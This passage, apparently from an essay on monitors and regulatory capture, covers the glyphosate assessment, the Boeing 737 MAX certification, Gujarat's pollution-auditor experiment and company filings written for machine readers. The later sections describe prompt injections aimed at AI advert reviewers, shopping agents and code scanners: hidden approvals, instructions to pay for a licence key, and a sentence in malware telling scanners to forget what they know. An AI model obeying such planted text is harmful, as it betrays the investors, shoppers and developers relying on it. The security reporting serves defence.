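The copying also removed the record of who had supplied the text. The dossier labelled one comment as a review by two named Monsanto scientists, but the BfR's report put it under the heading "Additional comments". The epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser later accused the BfR of falsifying the contents of studies, apparently without realising that the passages he objected to came from the applicants. If an expert witness could not tell whose opinion he was reading, other readers were unlikely to know to discount it.

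Germany's environment agency, the UBA, reviewed the published studies on environmental risks for the same report. It described its method in its own words, gave each study its own score and compared its approach with the applicants'. Only 2.5% of its text matched the dossier. The procedure therefore did not require an authority to adopt the applicants' literature review.

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden were not neutral. Burtscher-Schaden worked for the environmental organisation Global 2000, and both men had accused the BfR of copying before they began the study. Their percentages are still fairly reliable, because two outside plagiarism experts checked samples and anybody can download the raw data and repeat the comparison. Their conclusions about deception and the effect on the verdict depend much more on interpretation.

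The BfR has not denied reusing text. In its reply, *Unfounded allegations against scientific assessment authorities*, it said that authorities customarily include passages from a dossier after critically evaluating the original studies, and that more than 450 other pesticide substances had gone through the same approval procedure. In a later statement, which appears in Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent* (2019), the institute added that it reviews the originals of all reported studies and rejects every accusation of deliberate deception. Its president also argued that the standards for scientific publications do not apply to an assessment report because it is an administrative document.

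The broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk examined 25 other pesticide assessments by European authorities and found unattributed copying in 15, which gives some support to the claim that copying was normal. The president's argument is also a reasonable answer to a charge of academic plagiarism, but it leaves open whether the BfR formed its own view of the published studies, which matters more for capture.

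Matching text is not enough to answer that question, because an official who reads a study, agrees with the applicants' summary and pastes it into the report produces the same page as an official who never opened the study. The grades are more informative. If an independent reviewer would agree with the applicants 95% of the time, and each grade is a separate judgement, the chance of agreement on all 58 is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. With a 99% agreement rate, the chance is about 56%.

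A perfect match is therefore surprising unless the scale leaves very little room for disagreement. The scale does limit disagreement somewhat, because a study can earn the top grade only if it follows Good Laboratory Practice, formal rules for safety tests that academic researchers usually don't follow. That could explain why no published study got the top grade, but not why the BfR's remarks were the same as the applicants'.

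At least one error passed from the dossier into the BfR's draft. In a 2009 mouse study from the manufacturer Nufarm, no untreated animals had malignant lymphoma, but there were 1, 2 and 5 cases at the low, medium and high doses. The applicants concluded that glyphosate did not cause cancer in mice. In its 2014 consultation draft, the BfR agreed and stated that malignant lymphoma had not increased, although another volume of the same report had already mentioned the rise. In March 2015, the BfR instead described a weak increase that was not statistically significant. Five months later, it reported that the increase with dose was statistically significant.

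That correction was part of a wider reanalysis, which found eight significant increases in tumours across the mouse studies. The BfR had missed seven of them because it relied on the companies' statistics. It dismissed the increases as chance findings and did not change its verdict.

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden conclude that copying influenced the BfR's judgement that glyphosate was safe. The mouse studies show that relying on the applicants affected the evidence in the draft, but not that an assessment without copying would have reached a different verdict, since the BfR kept its conclusion after correcting the statistics. The BfR also maintains that it based its judgement on cancer mainly on an addendum responding to IARC, not on the original report. Representatives of IARC and the EPA attended EFSA's expert meeting on that addendum.

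The BfR points out that regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and New Zealand also decided against classifying glyphosate as carcinogenic. Their decisions support the verdict, but less strongly than the same number of fully independent reviews would. The BfR itself says that manufacturers must carry out the required safety tests at their own expense, so agencies that examine the same tests share a source even if each does its own analysis.

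In its chapters on published studies, the BfR not only relied on the applicants' judgements but presented them as its own. That is a serious failure of independence, but it falls short of the Carpenter and Moss standard. The law required the applicants to submit a literature review, so submitting one is not evidence that they meant to mislead, and nobody has shown that the final verdict moved in their favour. If the monitor were an AI model, its principal could have it grade the 58 studies once with access to the applicants' grades and once without, and count how many of its grades changed.

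### Withholding and the Boeing 737 MAX

The BfR could correct the lymphoma result because it had the original data. Part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked an important fact about the Boeing 737 MAX and was unaware of the gap.

In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a plane that airlines had flown for decades. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS automatically adjusted the tail to push the nose down. If the sensor was faulty, the software could push the plane into a dive. MAX jets crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people.

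The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need before they can move from an older model to a new one. Airlines save money if their pilots can switch after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator.

The group knew about an early version of MCAS that would operate only at high speed, in conditions airline pilots would rarely encounter. Boeing later extended the software to low speeds, such as those shortly after take-off, but the group did not learn of the change. It believed MCAS had little to do with ordinary flights, so it left the software out of its July 2017 report on the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s. It also required only computer-based training for pilots who already flew the older model.

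In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the group (U.S. Department of Justice, *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). Prosecutors alleged that Boeing had failed to give the group essential details about MCAS and had left them out of manuals and training materials (JURIST, *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy*, 2021). Boeing admitted in court documents that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software (AVweb, *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement*).

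Milgrom's sceptical inspector assumes that any information a party withholds is bad news. The group could not protect itself this way, because its description of MCAS looked complete and had once been accurate.

The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure prepared the final report of a congressional investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots "in several critical instances", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

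JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five factors that committee staff identified behind the plane's failures. Two, production pressure and faulty assumptions about the design, concern Boeing's engineering and management. The other three are a culture of concealment, Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight system, and "conflicted representation", which refers to the FAA authorising some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. These employees owe a duty to the FAA but draw their salaries from Boeing, so Boeing had some influence over who did the monitoring as well as what the monitor knew.

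It remains unclear who at Boeing was responsible for the withholding. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing blamed two low-level employees. In October 2021, a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot for the MAX, on charges of deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. A jury acquitted him of every charge on 23 March 2022, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The acquittal makes it harder to treat the episode as the work of one or two individuals, but it does not show that the group had the information it needed.

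The case against the company lasted much longer. Under the 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, which Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing to Pay $2.5 Billion to Resolve Charges* breaks down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of those killed and a $243.6 million penalty. In return, the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing took steps to comply with anti-fraud laws for three years. In May 2024, the department decided Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty, as FLYING's *Boeing to Plead Guilty in DOJ 737 Max Crash Cases* reported.

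That plea never took effect. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because he thought it gave the court too small a role in choosing Boeing's independent monitor. The department reached a new agreement in 2025 that did not require a guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the charge that November at the department's request. The evidence that Boeing deceived the FAA therefore includes the company's own admission but no criminal verdict.

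This case comes closer to meeting the Carpenter and Moss standard than the air-toxics rules or the glyphosate assessment do. The public interest is specific, since pilots should know about software that can push the nose down and be trained well enough to respond. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the regulator, and the omission from the group's report resulted from what the group didn't know.

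The effect on training requirements is a little harder to establish. The FAA required simulator training when it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. That suggests the group might have asked for more training in 2017 if it had known about the change, but by 2020 the FAA also knew about two crashes. Disclosure also might not have prevented both crashes. Fortune reported that the Lion Air pilots in Indonesia did not know about MCAS, but the Ethiopian Airlines pilots did and still could not control the plane.

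Carpenter and Moss also require the influence to be consistent or repeated. The group made one decision about one aircraft, but that decision governed the training of American MAX pilots until the FAA grounded the plane in 2019. On training alone, this looks like informational capture through fraud, with a lasting effect. It does not show that Boeing had captured the FAA as a whole, since an agency that changes its requirements once it learns the truth may only have been deceived. The broader charge depends on the House staff's findings about Boeing's influence over oversight.

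An AI monitor in place of the group's staff would have had the same outdated description of MCAS, and however carefully it read, it could not have learned from that description that the software had changed. It would have needed other evidence, such as engineering records or its own simulator tests.

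## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the monitor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors at a random half of a group of polluting factories and left the other half alone. They then had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements in both halves. The experiment came much closer to showing what a regulator would have decided with a different source of information, which nobody could observe in the American and European cases.

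### When plants hired their own auditors

In 1995, farmers took the state government to court because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside experts. This history comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The audits were supposed to make up for the state pollution control board having too few staff to inspect every polluting plant.

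An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to conduct audits.

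These safeguards did not stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a payment paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board wasn't following up on them, and lost.

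The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the readings independent engineers took for the same pollutant. The engineers found 59% of readings over the limit, while the auditors reported 7%.

Many auditors seem to have simply written down a safe number, even for plants that were clean. Bunching below the limit does not prove fraud by itself, because plants might spend just enough on pollution control to pass, or the industry might have persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants already met. But in either case the engineers' readings would have bunched too, and they did not. Plants could also have cleaned up for the auditors, whose visits they knew about in advance, but not for the engineers, who arrived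 unannounced. That might explain part of the gap, but not why the engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors did.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to use a private auditor. The researchers put 233 of them into a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

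1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat $900, which covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
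4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050, so average pay stayed at $900.

An honest auditor's reading can differ from a back-check if emissions change between the two visits, so the accuracy score had to allow for such differences. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely they varied. They then averaged the results, giving water and air equal weight. Averaging tends to cancel out random differences but not consistent underreporting. However, an auditor who understated one pollutant and overstated another could also get a good score.

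Near the end of the second year, the same colleges did back-checks at plants that hired their own auditors. Nobody had told these auditors to expect back-checks, and the results did not affect their pay.

### Effect on the audit reports

The new system made the reports much more accurate, as the figures from Duflo and colleagues show:

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
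|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average difference between audit and back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors in the new system still reported too many particle readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

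Differences in honesty between the auditors in each system do not explain the result. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, readings under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, close to the 15-point difference across all firms. The same comparison is less conclusive for the gap between audits and back-checks, where the sample was much smaller and the estimate was not statistically significant.

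About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could also bias the results. That share was similar in both groups, and the findings on compliance barely changed when the researchers reweighted the data to resemble the full set of plants.

This evidence comes closer to the Carpenter and Moss standard for capture than anything in the EPA, glyphosate or Boeing cases. The pollution limits define the public interest, and the back-checks measure how far the reports departed from it across many plants. The researchers did not observe particular plants asking for false numbers. But both plants and auditors described reports as something a plant could buy, and the same audit firms reported more pollution when the plants no longer hired them.

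### Effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, reports this as a 28% reduction in air and water pollutant emissions. The fall was mostly in water pollution. The estimated effect on air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

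The share of readings within the legal limits was 57% at plants that hired their own auditors and less than three percentage points higher under the new system, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which did not necessarily get within the limits.

The board's penalties may explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An accurate report was therefore a much greater threat to an extreme polluter than to a plant slightly over the limit.

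The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. The estimate depends partly on several very high readings at plants that hired their own auditors. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the high readings genuine because those plants had records of violations. They also estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but described these numbers as far from definitive.

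### Which parts of the package mattered

Plants in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. A well-paid auditor whose work nobody checks can keep the money and invent the readings, or accept a side payment from the plant.

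Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that taking readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about $520 more per audit, while the new system paid only about $420 more than the old one. On average, honesty was slightly unprofitable unless the auditor also feared losing future work. Back-checks create that fear and raise the bribe a plant would have to offer, which is consistent with the economic model of collusion.

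Bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other parts of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Plants that hired their own auditors showed no such jump. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonuses probably improved accuracy, though they stress that this comparison is not experimental.

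Other explanations are possible. The researchers made new auditor assignments at the start of each year, and 27 firms worked in the new system in the second year, up from 18 in the first. Seasonal changes in emissions might also produce a jump each January that only auditors who took real measurements, rather than inventing them, would record.

The separate evidence on back-checks is weaker. When a college had recently checked one of a firm's audits for plants that hired it themselves, the firm's reports on such plants became more accurate. Recent checks made no difference in the new system, where auditors already expected them. This pattern is consistent with the risk of a check changing behaviour, but Duflo and colleagues treat the result as tentative.

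The reform also replaced a very weak system, in which plants could buy a report for less than the measurements cost. Random assignment and back-checks might achieve much less where auditors already have some independence, or where a good audit requires years of familiarity with the client. For financial auditors, who must learn a company's books, the researchers suggest assignments longer than a year.

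### Inspectors who choose where to look

Random assignment worked in Gujarat as part of a package that stopped plants from choosing their own auditors. In a second experiment, run alongside the first, the same four researchers tested whether a regulator should also take choices away from its inspectors, this time using the board's own inspectors instead of private auditors. The argument for doing so is that an inspector who decides which plants to visit can avoid the ones that offer favours.

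J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly selected 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections. Each selected plant was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Inspectors could not choose which plants got the extra visits. The other 479 plants continued under the usual arrangements.

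In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that the extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections uncovered fewer extreme violators than the ones the board chose. Under its usual practice, the board visited half the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits.

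For example, suppose that 10 out of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the board can make 20 more inspections. If it picks plants at random, it will find two of the ten on average. An inspector who uses her experience to choose plants and finds six will have found three times as many, even though her other 14 visits find none. The difference matters more because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a random visit that found a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to lead to a punishment that would change the plant's behaviour.

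To compare the two approaches, Duflo and colleagues built a model of the board's decisions and estimated its main parameters from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though random assignment is a fairly low standard. They also found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

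The threefold figure comes from a model that assumes the board picks its targets to reduce pollution as much as possible. An inspector who took bribes would pick them differently. The model therefore shows how useful discretion is to a well-intentioned regulator with poor information, but not how much a captured regulator would abuse it. The finding that the board's own visits caught more extreme violators does not rely on this assumption, and it suggests that the inspectors were not systematically protecting the worst polluters.

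American evidence suggests the same. Kang and Silveira estimated a model of how regulators enforce water-quality rules and found that removing the regulators' discretion would make enforcement more expensive and lower compliance among the most harmful polluters.

A plant has less influence over its monitor when rules fix who she is and how she is paid. If rules also fix where she looks, she can't use what she knows to decide what to inspect. This is a reason to be careful with proposals to bind monitors, human or AI, to a fixed checklist or a fixed rate of inspection. Discretion is harder to justify if the monitored party supplies the information that guides it, because a plant that controls the warning signs an inspector sees can steer her elsewhere.

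Random selection is still useful for checking the monitor. If the engineering colleges had repeated only the readings that looked suspicious, they could not have estimated how often auditors lied overall, and a careful auditor could have avoided suspicion by inventing plausible numbers. A regulator can let its inspectors follow their judgement and still repeat a random sample of their work.

### What survived after the experiment

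The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but a court had ordered the audits, so the board also needed the court's approval. The board introduced the changes in January 2015. According to J-PAL, the board's software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. The plants pay a fixed fee.

3ie found that in 2019, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements, although the approved plan had included these back-checks. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and had left the rest for later. No official gave a specific reason. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have used their influence. If the auditors did, they would have escaped monitoring in much the same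 way as the plants once did.

Without back-checks, the board cannot pay auditors for accuracy or measure whether their reports have remained truthful. The experiment also provides little evidence of how well assignment and fixed fees work alone, because every auditor in the new system faced back-checks. The 80% fall in false reports therefore reflects the full package over two years and may overstate what the permanent version achieves.

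Gujarat has also begun to collect some readings without auditors. Plants across the state have installed devices that send the board live measurements of particles in their emissions. J-PAL reports that in Surat, plants in a market for emission permits polluted 20% to 30% less than plants under the ordinary rules. Both groups already had the devices, so the difference reflects the market and doesn't show the effect of live monitoring alone.

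Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of Gujarat's audit reform, but by 2019 neither state had changed its system. Unlike Gujarat, they had no established body of auditors and no court order requiring audits, and their plants continued to certify their own compliance once a year.

The national government adopted part of the idea in the Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025. Only registered auditors may carry out environmental audits under the rules, and Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) lists random assignment among the rules' main features. Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

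## Company reports, adverts and software written for machine readers

A public company in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them in an online archive called EDGAR. Many of the readers are programs that score the text for investors. The investor is the principal, the program is the monitor, and the company gains from a favourable score. The company can't choose its monitor the way factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, but it can change the text that the program scores.

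### How machine readers changed company filings

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, tested whether companies write their reports for machine readers. They used EDGAR's logs, which recorded the internet address behind each download from 2003 to mid-2017. They counted an address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 (39% of all downloads) to 165 million in 2016 (78%).

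A program may download a filing without analysing its text, so these figures are an upper limit on machine reading. But five of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for computer-driven trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Profitable trades also came sooner after filings by companies with more machine downloads.

Cao and colleagues estimated machine readership for each of about 325,000 filings from downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. They also scored how easily a program could process each filing, for example by separating tables from text and finding column headings. Companies with more machine readers filed reports that were easier to process. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads, roughly a sixfold increase, was associated with a score 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Downloads by people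 made no difference. Most of the improvement came before 2009, when the SEC began requiring companies to file machine-readable financial data.

Wording is harder to study, since a company may use fewer negative words simply because business is good. Cao and colleagues addressed this by using a change in how programs measured tone. Researchers had long counted negative words with a general-purpose dictionary from Harvard. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents, having found that almost three-quarters of the words on Harvard's negative list, such as "liability", aren't usually negative in finance. The new list became widely used in trading programs. A company writing for those programs would therefore have had a new reason to avoid the words on that list, but not the words on Harvard's.

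Until 2011, the use of words from the new list followed similar trends at companies with many machine readers and companies with few. Afterwards, filings with six times the expected machine downloads contained about one fewer of these words per thousand, compared with an average of 16. Words on the Harvard list did not become rarer, which suggests that managers were swapping in synonyms.

The words that declined most include some that an investor would want to find, such as "restatement" (a correction to published accounts), "misstatement", "alleged" and "omitted". Words in this group became 10% to 35% less frequent. The overall result held after Cao and colleagues allowed for actual restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, which might have become less common as companies recovered from the financial crisis.

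The date of the change is slightly uncertain because Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in 2009. A second change, after Google released BERT in 2018, makes coincidence less likely. BERT is a language model that can judge the tone of a whole sentence, so swapping single words is less useful against it. By 2019, negative sentences had declined more at companies whose investors were hiring AI staff than at other companies.

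Companies did not remove every negative word, presumably because doing so has drawbacks. If every company could sound cheerful without consequences, investors could learn nothing from tone. The use of negative words fell less in industries with a high risk of lawsuits and more at companies that were about to raise money.

This evidence shows that the reports changed, but not that investors made worse decisions. Cao and colleagues found that scores based on the new list predicted share returns less well after 2011, as expected if companies had learned to manipulate them. But trading signals often weaken after publication anyway. Machine readers could also make other parts of a report more honest. *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, by Cao, Liang and Moon, argues that financial statements are easier to verify than tone, so machine readers could leave managers less discretion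 over those statements.

### Writing for language models

Investors now use language models for the same work. PwC's *When AI becomes the reader* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 62% of investors used AI to analyse filings and earnings-call transcripts. Language models have no published list of negative words, but a company can run its draft through the models that investors use and revise it until the summaries look right. PwC, which sells reporting services, recommends testing in advance how AI might interpret a report, though it says the purpose is to prevent misunderstanding.

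*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses language models to write alternative versions of earnings calls and test how particular changes in wording would affect analysts' beliefs. A company could use the same method to choose the most flattering version of its own call.

Much of the public advice is harmless. Romanek's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* suggests consistent terms, clear headings and specific figures, such as "Adjusted EBITDA increased 12%" instead of a vague remark about progress. These changes would also help human readers.

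There is little evidence of companies writing documents to mislead machine readers. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss unwelcome facts, but it names none of them. Its main example is a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, in which students try to get a better response from a model by reordering the sections of an annual report without rewriting anything. This works on some models because they are less likely to use information in the middle of a document. Other students try to undo the bias.

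*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes retrieving a disclosure from using it in a judgement. A model that finds a footnote when asked may still ignore it when rating the company, so an investor who tests only retrieval could miss this weakness and trust the rating too much.

*The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tries to measure the trend directly. Bar-Hava had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 management discussions, the part of an annual report where executives explain the results, from 20 large American companies. Scores for machine-oriented writing rose between 2021 and 2024. By 2024, over 60% of the companies scored high on both machine-oriented writing and signs of manipulation, such as upbeat language alongside poor results. The two models mostly agreed, but they could share the same mistakes. The scale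 for machine-oriented writing also counts structured formatting, so a company that used formatting only to help people find things would score higher too.

Companies can also respond by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compares companies before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies whose analysts had technical training, and so were more likely to use AI, cut their management forecasts by 19.8% relative to other companies. Milgrom argued that a sceptical reader treats silence as bad news, and the paper's proposed explanation reverses part of that argument. If an AI assistant sometimes invents a forecast for a company that never made one, the company's silence is less noticeable and hiding bad news becomes safer. In 10,000 queries about forecasts, ChatGPT 3.5 was more likely to be wrong about companies that had withheld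 information.

That model is now several generations old, and the researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could explain the decline. Companies also don't always disclose less when their reports become easier to read. *Reading Is Not Using* cites a 2019 study by Blankespoor in which companies disclosed more detail after a mandate made their reports easier to process.

Companies also use AI to write their reports, which is not in itself a sign of manipulation. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than five million sentences about business risks, in which investors seemed to learn less from sections with more AI-drafted text. *More Than Human* found that AI-written language in earnings calls was more positive but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used it less.

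### Commands aimed at advert reviewers and code scanners

Some authors have addressed the monitor directly. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI advert reviewer approve it, many of them invisible to a human visitor. One claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind.

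Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an advert reviewer in use. It is also unclear whether any AI reviewer ever read this page. The scammer may have made so many attempts only because they did not know which would succeed.

Unit 42 also found a site impersonating a betting company, where visible text at the foot of the page recommended the site to AI systems as the only trusted source. A personal website contained hidden text instructing AI systems to rate its owner "extremely qualified". Another page was written to make shopping agents buy running shoes, and another to make AI systems produce the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 had little information about which attempts worked, so its severity ratings, including "critical", reflect what the author wanted rather than any damage done.

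*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, built an agent and sent it to two malicious websites, using 26 language models in turn. On a fake documentation page, hidden text told agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and four of the 26 models made the payment. The other site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and its hidden text told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Two models rated it as legitimate, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

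The DeBank result fits the economic models, in which a monitor needs evidence that the monitored party doesn't control. But Zscaler ran the tests in its own sandbox with its own agent, so the results do not show how often deployed systems fail.

Software authors have also written text for machine readers. In late 2025, Koi Security examined a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular tool for checking code but stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers. Its author had also put a sentence in the source code that no part of the program used, telling the reader to forget everything it knew and claiming that the code was legitimate and had passed internal testing. The sentence would be useful only if an AI scanner read and believed it.

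Koi did not know whether the sentence had fooled any scanner, but its own scanner flagged the package because of it.

OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed the package as malicious in February 2024, but it was still available in December 2025, when The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads. The planted sentence may have had nothing to do with the package staying up so long. According to Koi, npm took no action on the original finding, and the attacker kept publishing new versions that the databases did not flag. The version label in a later entry, Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2@0.0.1-security vulnerabilities*, suggests that npm eventually replaced the package with a placeholder.

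Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Koi all sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they benefit if customers consider the threat serious. That interest gives little reason to doubt that the pages and the package existed, and the public databases independently list the package as malware. Claims that such attacks are spreading or becoming more dangerous call for more caution, because none of the three has shown that planted text changed the verdict of a monitor in actual use.

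### Where clear writing becomes manipulation

A company that adds headings to its tables and a scammer who hides an approval in a web page are both writing for machines. Three questions might help distinguish them: whether people can see the text, whether it is true, and whether the technique would still work if the author disclosed it to the principal.

| Practice | Visible to people? | True? | Would it work if disclosed? |
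|---|---|---|---|
| Clear headings and consistent terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data tags that the SEC requires | Not on the page | If accurate | Yes |
| Softer synonyms for listed words | Yes | Usually | Less well |
| Bad news moved to the middle | Yes | Yes | Less well |
| False reassurance in source code | Yes, in the code | No | No |
| Hidden approval in an advert | No | No | No |

Visibility is the easiest of these to check, and checking it catches both the scam advert and the hidden prompts that some researchers have put in manuscripts. But ordinary readers can't see the SEC's data tags either, and those are useful as long as they match the figures on the page. A better rule would require hidden text to mean the same as what people can see. That rule would still miss the sentence in the npm package, because anyone who opened the source code could read it.

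The sentence in the package is untruthful, as is Schlichtkrull's invented refund. But a bare order to approve something is neither true nor false, and a report that puts its losses in the middle may be entirely accurate. Persuasive product descriptions can also mislead a shopping agent without making any false statements.

Disclosure deals with more of these cases. Romanek can publish advice about headings because headings help even when everyone knows why they are there. If a company admitted that it had moved its losses to the middle of the report so that a model would miss them, investors could have the model read each section separately. If it admitted avoiding the word "restatement", they could add its synonyms to the list. But some techniques still work, and still harm the principal, after they are disclosed. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the factories gain from the test even though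 the inspector knows they designed it.

An instruction to a machine can also pass all three tests. In a visible notice at the start of its article, Unit 42 asks AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it reproduces. The notice is honest and probably useful. Yet an agent that obeys it is following instructions from a web page, the same behavior the scammer with the military glasses hoped to exploit.

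False statements and hidden text that contradicts the visible page are reasonable grounds for rejecting a document. It is much harder to prove why an author chose softer synonyms or rearranged sections, and a ban on these changes would also catch ordinary editing. An investor can instead reorder the report or substitute plainer words, then have the model rate the company again. If the rating changes, the model is responding to presentation, and the investor can average the ratings across several versions without deciding whether the company meant to exploit this weakness.

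## Hidden commands in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

In 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States sanctioned several people for filings that contained hidden commands to AI systems. A court can question the author of such a filing and punish the attempt, while an investor who suspects that a company wrote its report to mislead a language model can do little except adjust the rating. The judges' decisions also often record who planted the text and what it did, which the security companies rarely knew about the web pages they found.

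### The petition in Parauapebas

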